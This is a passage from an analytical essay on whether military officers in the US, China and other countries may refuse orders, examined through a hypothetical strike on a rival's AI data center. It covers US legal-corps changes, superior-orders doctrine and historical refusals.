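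Hegseth said on television that he wanted lawyers who would give sound constitutional advice and not try to be "roadblocks to anything that happens". When asked later to clarify, he said he wanted the best possible lawyers to give the best recommendations "no matter what lawful orders that are given", according to a radio report by Walsh (2025). He added that the previous officeholders had not been well suited.

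The former Navy lawyer answered that dismissing lawyers as roadblocks is hard to reconcile with at least the spirit of a law protecting independent legal advice. He feared that the administration would fill the posts with officers less likely to resist unlawful orders. Baker and colleagues, all former military judges or senior military lawyers, responded less directly, with a primer on what judge advocates do. They argued that obeying the law of armed conflict keeps troops disciplined and allies willing to help, and they quoted generals who said they relied heavily on their lawyers.

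The dismissals did not remove anyone who reviews strikes. Baker and colleagues explain that the judge advocates general belong to the administrative chain of command and do not advise commanders in the field. However, they direct and train the lawyers who do. A colonel advising a combatant commander can see that the most senior military lawyers were dismissed for being obstacles, and may phrase the next objection more softly. This seems to be the most serious harm the critics describe, though it would be very hard to measure.

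### What has changed in the legal corps since

The Air Force had no permanent top lawyer for the rest of 2025. Hegseth eventually chose Major General Christopher Eason, a former Oklahoma National Guardsman. *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026) reports that every previous holder of the post had risen through the active-duty legal corps. Eason withdrew the authority of all his predecessors' legal opinions, effective September 1, 2026. The Air Force explained that many cited obsolete regulations and that lawyers could still consult them as background. The opinions mostly dealt with matters like promotions, discharges and grievances, so the withdrawal is probably less alarming than it sounds.

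On March 11, 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to divide legal work more clearly between judge advocates and civilian general counsels. A Pentagon insider told Defense One, in *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), that the aim was probably to shift decisions to the general counsels, who are political appointees. The order, published by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name under Trump) as *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), gives only limited support to this suspicion. In it, Hegseth recommended leaving the law of armed conflict, cyber law and military operations with the judge advocates, and told the services to preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence. Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former judge advocate, agreed that military lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians and hoped the change would place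 more military lawyers near commanders.

Two months later, Hegseth created a panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, to review the whole military legal system. He had already disbanded a 13-member independent panel that reported to Congress (Military Times, *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026). Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, called this an attempt to take oversight away from Congress (Defense One, *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system*, 2026). Hegseth wrote that he did not intend to diminish the role of legal experts.

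The number of uniformed lawyers has not fallen much, if at all. The Air Force told Defense One in December 2025 that it had 1,236, about nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy's count had risen from about 1,000 to about 1,030. But the Navy's legal corps had lost roughly 150 of its 700 civilian employees, and the administration had approved lending more than 600 judge advocates to the Justice Department as immigration judges. In June 2026 the Senate advanced a measure to investigate such assignments (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*).

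In July, the chairman's legal counsel, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, announced that he would retire almost a year early. He told Rutledge that the job had kept him apart from his wife for two years (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, 2026). There is no public evidence that he left over a legal dispute.

Congress has mostly responded by asking for explanations. The compromise version of the 2026 defense bill would give the secretary five days after removing a judge advocate general to tell Congress why. One former military lawyer told Defense One that the Pentagon would probably give a generic reason. It often says only that it has lost trust and confidence in an officer.

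### How an Office of Legal Counsel opinion protects people who rely on it

The Office of Legal Counsel is part of the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring federal prosecutions. If the office has advised that a strike is lawful, then to bring charges over it, the department would have to prosecute people for following its own advice. Federal courts also recognize a defense, based on fairness, for people who reasonably relied on an official assurance that their actions were legal.

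The CIA's interrogation program is the best-known example. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved methods that included waterboarding, and it later withdrew some of its opinions. In April 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder nonetheless announced that the department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within that advice. Congress had already given such interrogators a legal defense in 2005, with good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice as an important factor.

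For a soldier, the opinion matters mainly because it strengthens the defense of superior orders under Rule 916(d). A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or that this was obvious, when the government's own specialists had found it lawful. The commentary in the Manual for Courts-Martial also suggests that relying on an authorized agency's pronouncement may sometimes be a defense, whereas relying on a lawyer's advice is not enough by itself. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion therefore gives a commander more protection than advice from his own staff judge advocate.

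A lawyer's opinion rests on stated facts, and people who know those facts are false or who go beyond the approved plan lose much of its protection. Foreign and international courts need not accept the opinion, and it should not excuse an order that anybody would recognize as murder.

An officer who refuses gets no such help from the opinion. He would have to persuade a military judge that the Justice Department was wrong, and it would be hard to call an order patently unlawful when the department had defended it at length. The opinion may also be secret, so an officer further down the chain of command might know it exists but be unable to examine its reasoning.

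James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military court and lead author of the primer, told an audience in October 2025 that he feared the administration was asking the office to override judge advocates' advice on strikes against alleged drug smugglers, according to Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes*. Lepper later said serving lawyers had told him that they received most legal opinions from above and only had to implement them.

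James McPherson, a former judge advocate general of the Navy, said at the same event that a lawyer in this position can still document his own doubts and offer to draft legal guidance for the commander to send to his superiors, which could protect the commander later. Baker put more of the burden on the commander, saying that once the lawyer has advised that something is unlawful, "the commander owns it now" and may have to risk his career over it.

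The Office of Legal Counsel's published opinions on military strikes mostly concern the president's power to order them. A combatant commander could accept such an opinion on an attack against AI infrastructure and still object to the target, because the opinion would not establish that a particular data hall in China does military work. The commander would have far less room to object if the office had also concluded that frontier data centers are military objectives.

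### Do lawyers obstruct too much or approve too much?

Hegseth's complaint draws on his time in Iraq. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he recalls a military lawyer telling his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade launcher until the man aimed it at them with the intent to fire. Hegseth told his men to ignore this. Such a rule can get soldiers killed, and it is stricter than the law of armed conflict requires when the man is an enemy fighter. But commanders set the rules of engagement, and they often make them stricter than the law for policy reasons. A defense secretary who dislikes the rules can have them changed without dismissing any lawyers.

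The complaint is stronger when lawyers blur what the law requires with what they consider prudent. Baker and colleagues say judge advocates should keep the two separate. A commander who mistakes advice to be cautious for a legal prohibition may abandon a lawful attack, and nobody outside the headquarters would find out. A lawyer quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) finds the complaint less convincing. He points out that commanders can override their attorneys, and thinks senior leaders resent hearing about legal risk and want more "yes" men.

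The opposite complaint, that lawyers approve whatever leaders want, is mostly about senior civilian lawyers. In *Cuba Libre*, the retired judge advocates write that senior government lawyers find ways to argue the law and the facts to justify the president's actions. The Office of Legal Counsel's published opinions on the use of force partly support this claim, since they nearly always favor the president. But they are a biased sample, because lawyers who reject an option informally may never write an opinion on it.

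Lawyers at this level sometimes object. In 2011 the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel told President Obama that the air campaign in Libya needed congressional approval to continue unchanged beyond 60 days. Obama sided with other government lawyers, who thought approval was unnecessary, and the campaign went on.

Both complaints can be true, since command lawyers may be too cautious about a single shot while appointees in Washington are too willing to approve a war. For a strike on a rival's AI project, approving too readily looks like the greater danger. The most serious legal objection would be that the United States had no right to use force, and the Justice Department and the White House would settle that question before most judge advocates saw the plan. The command's lawyers would still review the target, but since 2025 they have had more reason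 to fear for their careers if they object.

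## Do officers in other countries have the same duty?

Officers in most democracies have roughly the same duty as American officers, to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly criminal ones. German soldiers may refuse a wider range of orders. China's criminal code punishes military disobedience with no exception for unlawful orders, so a Chinese officer ordered to attack an American data center would have very little legal basis for refusing.

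### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute is the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Its Article 33, quoted in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, holds people responsible for crimes they commit under orders unless three conditions all hold. The person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so this defense matters mainly for war crimes. A pilot misled by bad intelligence could probably use the defense, as under the American rule.

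The idea that obvious illegality defeats the defense is much older. In 1918 a German submarine sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a British hospital ship, and then fired on the lifeboats. A German court in Leipzig convicted two officers who had helped the submarine's commander, and rejected their plea that they were following orders. *論軍事抗命罪*, a comparison of disobedience laws by the Taiwanese military prosecutors Li and Li, contrasts this with the stricter rule at Nuremberg, where an order could reduce a defendant's punishment but not excuse the crime. Some lawyers still prefer the Nuremberg rule. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein defended it until his death in 2024, according to Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024).

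Judges have given little guidance on Article 33. The court first dealt with it in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamist police in Timbuktu. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* notes that the 822-page judgment does not reach superior orders until page 815.

British and American soldiers have to obey only lawful orders. Read literally, the first condition would therefore prevent Article 33 from ever protecting them, because they had no legal obligation to obey the unlawful order. A soldier whose country demands total obedience would meet the condition easily. Judges will probably avoid this odd result by asking only whether the soldier had a general duty to obey the person who gave the order.

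Britain, Germany and Japan have joined the International Criminal Court, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel have not. The court can try a non-member's nationals for war crimes, though not for aggression, if the crime took place on a member's territory. It could therefore in theory charge a Chinese officer who bombed a data center in Japan, but it would need a Security Council referral if the data center were in Virginia.

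### Israel's "black flag" test

Just before its Sinai campaign in October 1956, Israel declared a curfew on Arab villages inside the country. Villagers from Kafr Qasim who were out in their fields did not know about it, and Israeli forces, who had orders to shoot anyone breaking the curfew, shot them as they came home. Al-Monitor (2016) puts the dead at 49, including women and children. Officers in several nearby villages had similar orders, but most let people return home.

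The trial that followed in 1957 and 1958 established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law, according to *Black flag at a crossroads*. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality must "wave like a black flag" over the order. A merely formal or obscure breach of the law is not enough. The order must be one that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", a phrase quoted in Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*.

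The court convicted eight men and gave the longest sentence, 17 years, to a major. All of them were free by 1960. A separate court imposed a token fine on the brigade commander responsible for the curfew.

Like the American test, Halevy's works best when the person receiving the order can see the victims. In 2023 Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's internal security service, tried to apply it to an air strike. According to Just Security, he argued that the order for the May 9 strike was manifestly unlawful because commanders did not deny knowing that it would kill about ten innocent civilians. In earlier targeted killings, commanders had denied expecting such deaths.

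If Bachar is right, a pilot who was told that bombing a data center would kill ten engineers might have to refuse the order. That reading stretches the test a good deal, because whether ten deaths are excessive depends on the target's value. Reasonable officers can disagree about that, but not about shooting farmers on their way home.

### Germany and Major Pfaff

Under Germany's Soldiers Act, superiors may give orders only for official purposes and only in compliance with international law, German statutes and service regulations. Soldiers must obey orders, but ignoring one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose is not disobedience. They must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who obeys such an order anyway is guilty only if he knew it was criminal or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew.

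The last rule is close to American law. The exception for human dignity goes further, because an order can be degrading without being a crime.

German courts have also punished soldiers of another state for obeying its orders. In 1972 an East German border guard shot a man who was swimming to West Berlin. Li and Li recount that the guard received a certificate and a bonus the next day. After reunification a Berlin court convicted him and gave him a suspended sentence of one year and ten months, and the European Court of Human Rights found no fault with the conviction in 2001. Three senior officials got prison terms ranging from about five to seven and a half years. A soldier whose government excuses him may therefore lose that protection if the government falls.

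Major Florian Pfaff won the most notable German case about refusing orders. In 2003 he was helping develop management software for the German armed forces. Germany had opposed the invasion of Iraq, but it let American forces use their bases in the country and fly through its airspace. Pfaff asked whether his software might support the war, and his superiors could not rule it out. He considered the war illegal and refused orders to continue the work. A military court demoted him to captain.

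On June 21, 2005, the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff on the basis of the freedom of conscience in Germany's constitution. The judges found that he had made a genuine decision of conscience, so the orders did not bind him, and the armed forces should have offered him other work. They also expressed serious doubts about the legality of the invasion and of Germany's support for it, but they did not base the acquittal on a finding that the war was illegal.

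An American court-martial would not accept conscience as an excuse. The case is still relevant to AI infrastructure because Pfaff was a software developer whose work had only a remote and uncertain connection to the fighting. A German programmer told to build tools for corrupting a rival's training run could make a similar claim. But the judgment only excused Pfaff from one task, which his superiors could give to somebody else, and his refusal had no visible effect on the war.

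Austria's military penal code has an exception that would be more useful against a mistaken strike. As Li and Li quote it, a soldier is not punished for disobeying an order that changed circumstances have made obsolete, if carrying it out would risk serious harm. Serious harm includes property damage of more than 40,000 euros. Under such a rule, an officer who learned that the enemy's military had moved its work out of a data center overnight could lawfully decline to destroy the building, even if the attack would not be a crime.

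### Britain: Admiral Boyce and General Jackson

British service personnel can get up to ten years in prison for deliberately or recklessly disobeying a lawful command. English law has no general defense of superior orders, as the House of Lords remarked in a 1995 murder case against a soldier in Northern Ireland. On paper, British soldiers are in a harder position than Americans, because the law can punish them both for mistakenly refusing a lawful order and for mistakenly obeying an unlawful one.

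In 2006 a British court-martial heard a case much like Pfaff's. Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a Royal Air Force doctor, had refused to go to Iraq because he thought the war was illegal. The judge ruled the orders lawful because the Security Council had by then authorized foreign forces in Iraq, and the court-martial sentenced him to eight months in prison.

Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of Britain's armed forces, had raised the same issue before the invasion. On March 7, 2003, Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that a reasonable case could be made for war under existing UN resolutions, but that a new resolution would be the safest legal course. Boyce wanted a clear statement that the war was lawful, because Britain had joined the International Criminal Court and he worried about the legal position of the people he was sending to fight. He later said that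 if his soldiers went to prison, he wanted the politicians and lawyers responsible to go with them.

Boyce received his assurance within about a week. By then Goldsmith had decided that, on balance, the war would be lawful without a new resolution. The invasion began on March 20. In 2016 the Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, called the way the government had settled the legal question far from satisfactory, though it did not rule on whether the war was legal.

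Boyce never refused an order. His request made the government commit to a legal position and gave him influence for a few days, because invading over the objection of the country's top officer would have been very awkward for Blair. But government lawyers could satisfy him with a short written answer, which left him little ground for holding back. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion would have much the same effect on an American commander.

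General Sir Mike Jackson, the British commander of NATO's Kosovo force, successfully refused an order in June 1999. As NATO troops prepared to enter Kosovo, about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied Pristina airport. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements and take over part of the province, so he ordered Jackson to block the runways. Jackson refused and, by his own account, told Clark that he was not going to start World War III for him.

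Jackson objected because the order was dangerous and he doubted that Clark had the political backing to give it. He did not argue that it was illegal. He called General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, who took his side, and the US government did not insist. Neighboring countries denied Russia the use of their airspace, so the reinforcements never came, and Russia eventually agreed to join the peacekeeping force. Jackson later became head of the British Army.

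Jackson had an advantage that an American combatant commander lacks, because he answered to two chains of command. NATO governments keep ultimate authority over their own troops, so London could overrule Clark's order to a British officer. Without Guthrie's support, Jackson would probably have had to resign or give way. The story is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim that one sensible general can prevent a war.

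### What Chinese law requires

Chinese soldiers swear to obey the leadership of the Communist Party before they swear to obey orders. The oath appears in the Central Military Commission's *中国人民解放军内务条令（试行）* (2018), the regulations on daily life and duties in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping chairs the commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

Under Article 38 of these regulations, a subordinate who thinks an order does not fit the circumstances may suggest a change, but he must carry out the order resolutely if the commander does not change it. He may improvise only if a sharp change in the situation makes the order impossible to carry out and he has no time to ask. Even then, he must follow the commander's overall intent. The article does not mention unlawful orders.

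Under the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily's English text, 2020), a soldier who disobeys an order in wartime and so endangers an operation faces three to ten years in prison. If the disobedience causes heavy losses in a battle or campaign, the sentence can be death. The same penalties apply to a soldier who refuses to pass an order on. "Wartime" includes any time after the armed forces have received a mission for a military operation, so it would probably cover a surprise attack that China launched on a data center while officially at peace.

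The provision on disobedience in China's criminal code refers to "an order", whereas American and British law punish disobedience to a *lawful* order. The code does punish soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents during a war, and superiors who abuse their office by directing subordinates to violate their duties. But its chapter on military crimes does not specify what a soldier should do if ordered to commit such a crime. China's Civil Servant Law is clearer about civilian officials, who are held responsible if they carry out obviously illegal orders.

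China has also joined the 1977 treaty that defines military objectives. A Chinese attack on a civilian data center would therefore violate the treaty, but Chinese law gives an officer ordered to carry it out no clear way to refuse.

The commission revised the regulations in 2025. According to Xinhua's *中央军委主席习近平签署命令* (2025), the changes affect the oath, soldiers' duties and relations between ranks. Discipline rules issued at the same time appear to make objecting riskier. Lamont (2025), in *The “10 Disciplines” of Chinese Military Law at the Unit (danwei) Level*, points to vague new offenses such as "improper political behaviour that causes harmful effects". Another provision punishes putting one's own will above the organization. An officer who made the kind of suggestion Article 38 allowed could worry that his superiors would call it one of these offenses.

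One party document does allow some dissent. In 1980, after the Cultural Revolution, the party adopted principles that let members who disagree with a decision keep their opinion and argue for it internally. They must still carry the decision out, except in an extreme emergency when doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. On its face, this exception is broader than the American duty because it covers disastrous orders as well as criminal ones, but the party itself judges whether it applies.

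Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has limited its soldiers' duty to obey. Li and Li complained that its armed forces taught absolute obedience, backed by a penalty of death or life imprisonment for disobedience in wartime. *陸海空軍懲罰法新制簡介與展望*, by Chang and Chen, describes the new disciplinary law, in force since August 2025. Under it, if a soldier reports his objection, the superior becomes responsible for the order, but a soldier who carries out a criminal order to use force improperly can still be punished.

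### General Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989

Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from Beijing. On May 18, 1989, he left the hospital where he was recovering from a kidney stone to attend a meeting at the regional military headquarters. Protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks, and Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had decided to impose martial law. Xu's superiors told him to send 15,000 armed troops and 200 to 300 armored vehicles into the capital by May 20.

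Much of what is now known about the meeting comes from a six-hour video of Xu's secret trial, which leaked in late 2025. Three historians of the period considered the video authentic or saw no reason to doubt it, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025). The video dates the trial to March 17, 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025).

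Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English transcript, includes Xu's description of his objections. He had told his superiors that the protests were a mass political movement and that the government should resolve them by political means. If it had to use force, he said, the police should be enough, and field troops could wait in the suburbs. He feared that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. He proposed that senior party and government bodies discuss the decision, and said the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could do so too.

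Xu then said that his unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part. He passed the order by telephone to the army's political commissar, the party officer who shared command with him. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, adds that Xu's fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops. It was too late, because his superiors had decided on the night of the meeting to remove him.

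His refusal did not stop the operation. The 38th Group Army tried to enter Beijing on May 20 without him, but crowds of residents blocked it. Two weeks later the army shot its way in under a new commander, during a crackdown that killed hundreds of people and by some estimates thousands. Xu was sentenced to five years in prison. In 2011 he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

At the trial, prosecutors relied by analogy on the law against disobeying orders in wartime. Xu called the analogy forced because martial law was not a war. Today's criminal code rules out that argument because it treats martial law missions as wartime.

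Accounts conflict on whether Xu objected to receiving the order orally. Witnesses testified that he had called it inappropriate to issue such an order in the party's name, which he denied. Torigian suspects that Xu did mention the legislature but did not dispute the party's command of the army. The distinction mattered to the prosecutors because the party regards the idea of an army loyal to the state as a threat to its rule.

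### What outsiders know about Chinese practice

Outsiders can read China's criminal code and many of its regulations, but they know very little about how Chinese officers handle orders they doubt. General Xu's trial became public only through a leak, more than 35 years later. Outsiders can't tell how often commanders object in private, or whether any senior officer has refused an order since Xu. Because China holds such trials in secret, the absence of known refusals is weak evidence that officers always obey.

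The role of Chinese military lawyers is just as hard to judge. A 2015 decision of the Central Military Commission called for legal offices to review major decisions by party committees, but *Ruling the PLA According to Law* notes that the commission did not publish its decision. No public evidence shows that a lawyer has ever stopped or changed a Chinese military operation.

Xi does not seem to take obedience for granted. In an internal speech that Torigian quotes, Xi attributed the party's survival in 1989 to the army's loyalty and demanded that the party keep "absolute leadership" over it. Torigian asks what Chinese commanders might do if ordered to gamble in the Taiwan Strait, and whether they would see Xu as an inspiration or a warning. The same questions apply to an order to attack American data centers.

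### When only one side's officers may refuse

If American officers may refuse a criminal order and Chinese officers may not, refusal protects Chinese data centers from the United States but not American ones from China. This would be a poor reason to weaken the duty, even if a president saw it as a handicap, because the duty takes no lawful option away from the United States.

The difference is also smaller in practice than in law, since few plausible orders to strike a data center would be obvious crimes. Xu refused despite having no recognized right to do so. Either government could replace a reluctant commander within hours.

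The two countries probably differ more in what happens before the order. American planners work with lawyers who can question a target, and a general can object without committing an offense. A Chinese general who believes his leaders have misread an American AI project can make a suggestion, but the discipline rules give him reason to keep quiet. A leader's mistaken belief is therefore less likely to be challenged in China, and the United States can do almost nothing to change that.

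Allies add to the imbalance. An American strike on China might depend on bases, airspace or intelligence from Japan, Britain or another partner. That partner's government could withhold them, as the British government withheld its troops at Pristina. China has few allies whose help it would need to attack.

The asymmetry could also affect deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each side must believe that the other would disable its AI project. Chinese leaders who expected American generals to refuse might take the American threat less seriously, while American leaders would have no similar reason to doubt China's. How much weight Beijing gives to this is unknown. American officers have very rarely refused an order to use force, so a careful Chinese analyst would probably not count on a refusal.

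## What can an officer do about an order that is lawful but seems wrong?

An officer who thinks a lawful order is a mistake may argue against it, record an objection, report it or ask to leave the post, but refusing it is a crime. The most plausible mistaken attack on AI infrastructure would start with such an order, approved by government lawyers but based on a wrong estimate of a rival's progress.

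Suppose the secretary of defense orders the commander of Indo-Pacific Command to bomb a Chinese data center within two days. The Justice Department has approved the strike, and the building is used for some military work. The commander thinks the evidence of an imminent AI breakthrough is weak and expects China to retaliate. The table lists the commander's options, from mildest to most drastic.

| Step | What the law allows | Likely cost to the officer | Effect on the strike |
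|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | It is part of the job | Influence, and possibly the post | Stops it if the president listens |
| Formal objection | Allowed, if the officer still obeys | A reputation as an obstacle | May delay it while officials respond |
| Asking for the order in writing | Allowed, but an oral order is just as binding | Usually little | Delays it by hours at most, unless nobody will sign |
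| Reporting to an inspector general or Congress | A statute protects lawful reports | Reprisal, which is illegal but hard to prove | Rarely fast enough to matter |
| Asking to be relieved | Allowed, but the officer must obey until someone agrees | The post, and usually the career | Delays it until a deputy takes over |
| Retiring | Allowed with the government's approval | The career, though not the pension | Delays it until a deputy takes over |
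| Resigning in protest | Needs approval, and contemptuous words about the president are a crime | The career, and perhaps the pension | Stops it only if publicity changes minds in Washington |
| Refusing | A crime, though prosecutors may struggle to charge a commander who defies a civilian | Removal, and possibly prison | Delays it until a replacement obeys |

### Advice and formal objection

Senior officers have a good deal of room to argue against a bad policy before deciding whether to carry it out. Many wrongly believe that they must either comply in silence or leave, according to *Knowing When to Salute* (2008). Under section 151 of title 10, a member of the Joint Chiefs who disagrees with the chairman can submit a separate opinion, and the chairman must present it alongside his own. A combatant commander has no such right but reports directly to the secretary of defense and can object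 in person.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since April 2025, has had mixed results with private advice. He seemed skeptical early on about the expensive 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to *Balancing act*, a February 2026 CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky. He eventually recommended winding it down, and President Trump announced a ceasefire shortly afterward. Early in 2026 Caine warned colleagues at the Pentagon that a major attack on Iran would be complex and could cost American lives. One source told CNN that he was "pulling punches" when he spoke to Trump, which his spokesman denied. The bombing of Iran began on February 28.

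When advice is private, the president can also misreport it. Shortly before the attack, Trump wrote on social media that Caine thought a war with Iran would be "something easily won". A chairman can hardly contradict such a post without losing the confidential relationship that gives him influence.

A formal objection is harder to misreport. In September 2025 Caine hand-delivered memos to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon's policy chief, setting out his disagreements with a draft of the National Defense Strategy, which he thought underplayed the threat from China, among other things. Caine kept his job. In the data center case, a memo explaining why the intelligence was weak would force the secretary to either answer it or go ahead knowing that a written warning existed. That might get the intelligence checked again, which would be the most useful outcome if the estimate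 is wrong.

Officers have reason to worry about how civilian leaders will react to such a memo. QOSHE's *How Military Leaders Should Respond to Trump’s Norm-Busting* (2025), a repost of a Foreign Policy essay, reports that the administration removed some 15 senior officers in its first eight months, none for a grave fault such as insubordination. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation.

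### Written orders and outside reports

Asking for an order in writing can establish whether there is an order at all. A former judge of the highest military court explains in Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* (2020) that the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, often send the Pentagon "guidance". Such guidance is an order if it comes from the president and directs a military duty, but only a suggestion if it comes from the staff, including the national security adviser. Officials therefore customarily write "cabinet memos" to record what the president has directed.

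A commander who got a call from a White House aide ordering an attack on a data center could properly do nothing until the secretary of defense confirmed the order. Once the secretary had confirmed it, a commander who let the deadline pass while waiting for a written order would probably be disobeying. Asking for a written order is most useful when the order is impulsive, because somebody has to sign it, but an attack on China would almost certainly come with written orders anyway.

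If a judge advocate (a military lawyer) knows that someone in the service intends to break the law, professional rules allow the lawyer to raise it with more senior military lawyers, because the lawyer's client is the service, not the commander. This option does not help with an order that is lawful but unwise.

Section 1034 of title 10 protects service members from reprisal for lawful communications with members of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a department. Senior officers also promise at their confirmation hearings to give Congress their personal views when asked. But the plan for a secret strike is classified, so the commander could lawfully disclose it only to someone cleared to receive it. If told, a few well-placed senators might call the president and object, but they could not get a law passed in two days. An inspector general cannot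 suspend a military order.

This channel may also be weakening. In a speech to hundreds of generals and admirals in September 2025, Hegseth said he would curtail whistleblower and inspector general functions, according to Yahoo. He told officers whose hearts sank at his words to "do the honorable thing and resign".

### Leaving the post, or stalling

Generals who leave over a disagreement nearly always retire and keep their pensions, whereas resigning a commission can mean losing the pension. Four-star officers can seldom realistically ask for another assignment, because they hold that rank only while they serve in a four-star post.

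However the commander leaves, a deputy takes over and receives the same order. The deputy might take the departure as a warning and ask harder questions, or might conclude that asking questions ends careers. Milburn (2010), a Marine officer, adds in *Breaking Ranks* that the replacement might carry out the order in a way that does more harm. He also points out that junior troops cannot resign to avoid going to war, so he thinks a general with that privilege should use it to achieve more than a clear conscience.

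Some officers appear to obey an order but deliberately delay carrying it out, which soldiers call slow-rolling. In January 2010, Milburn surveyed 20 students at the Marine Corps War College from all the American services and two foreign countries. About a third preferred indirect methods such as stalling or leaking to trusted journalists and politicians. One Army colonel called slow-rolling the most common form of disobedience he had seen.

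Stalling might well delay a strike longer than an open refusal would. A commander could report that the tanker aircraft were not ready or ask for one more review of the target, and nobody in Washington could easily tell whether the reason was genuine. Stalling is also the least defensible option. Deliberate delay can be a crime, as disobedience or dereliction of duty, and it denies civilian leaders the chance to answer the objection. Milburn rejects it because an officer who stalls avoids responsibility for a judgment that may be wrong. His example was the integration of openly gay troops, which was still under debate in 2010. A commander who stalled on an order to integrate them could have sabotaged a policy that turned out well.

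### Do civilians have a right to be wrong?

The traditional answer, from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, is that the officer should obey. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957) he proposed "objective control", in which civilians leave officers a good deal of independence in purely military matters and officers stay out of politics. Obedience is central to his idea of a professional officer, and he wrote that a military man who receives a legal order "does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly".

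Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, holds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". He argues that officers can describe a threat expertly, but only civilians can decide how much danger the country should accept, because they answer to the voters. In the data center case, the commander knows better than the president whether bombers can reach the building, but has no special authority to decide how great a risk of war the country should run to stop a rival's AI project.

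Milburn argues that officers are sometimes obliged to disobey a legal order. He calls an order immoral if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or the officer's subordinates and its likely benefits do not clearly outweigh that harm. He bases his argument on the wording of the officer's oath and on professional codes that value moral courage. He thinks officers can challenge policy as well as strategy, because nobody can cleanly separate the two at the highest level. He suggests that military leaders might have been justified in refusing the 2003 decision to disband Iraq's security forces, which put thousands of armed and angry young men out of work. He also suggests that a top officer might insist on a vote in Congress before going to war.

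Paul Yingling, another lieutenant colonel, replied in *Breaking Ranks?* (2010) that this challenges the most important constitutional principle in a democracy, civilian control of the military. Yingling's own articles had criticized military leaders over Iraq and accused Congress of abdicating its war powers, so he was not defending silent generals. General Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the historian Richard Kohn had objected in 2007 that one person's idea of what is moral can differ from another's. Milburn answered that officers share a defined code of ethics. But his 20 respondents all said they would disobey some lawful orders, for reasons that ranged from needless deaths to not being able to look in the mirror afterward.

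Milburn's best argument is that officers should use their judgment when voters, Congress and the courts cannot act in time and the officer alone can prevent a calamity. A surprise strike on a data center fits this description rather well. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, answer that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public are responsible for checking contentious policies, not the military. Their answer is persuasive for a war that lasts months, but much less so for an attack that is over in a night.

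Even so, Milburn's test would be very hard to apply to this order. The commander would have to weigh the danger of war with China against the danger of a rival gaining a decisive weapon, and experts disagree about both. The damage from disbanding the Iraqi army looks predictable partly because we now know what followed. Milburn concedes that officers are fallible and leaves civilians free to fire those who disobey. He restated the argument in War on the Rocks nine years later, writing that the obligation grows with an officer's rank.

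American generals have mostly behaved as Huntington and Feaver recommend. A guest on a 2026 Lawfare podcast proposed two tests of civilian control, whether the president can fire any officer and whether the military will carry out policies it advised against. The guest thought the United States clearly passed the first and saw plenty of evidence, especially from the last 20 years, that it passed the second.

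### Should generals resign in protest?

Supporters of resignation often cite *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) by H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and later Trump's national security adviser. McMaster faults the Joint Chiefs of the 1960s for going along with President Lyndon Johnson's approach to Vietnam despite their doubts, and for keeping those doubts from Congress. Many readers concluded that the chiefs should have resigned.

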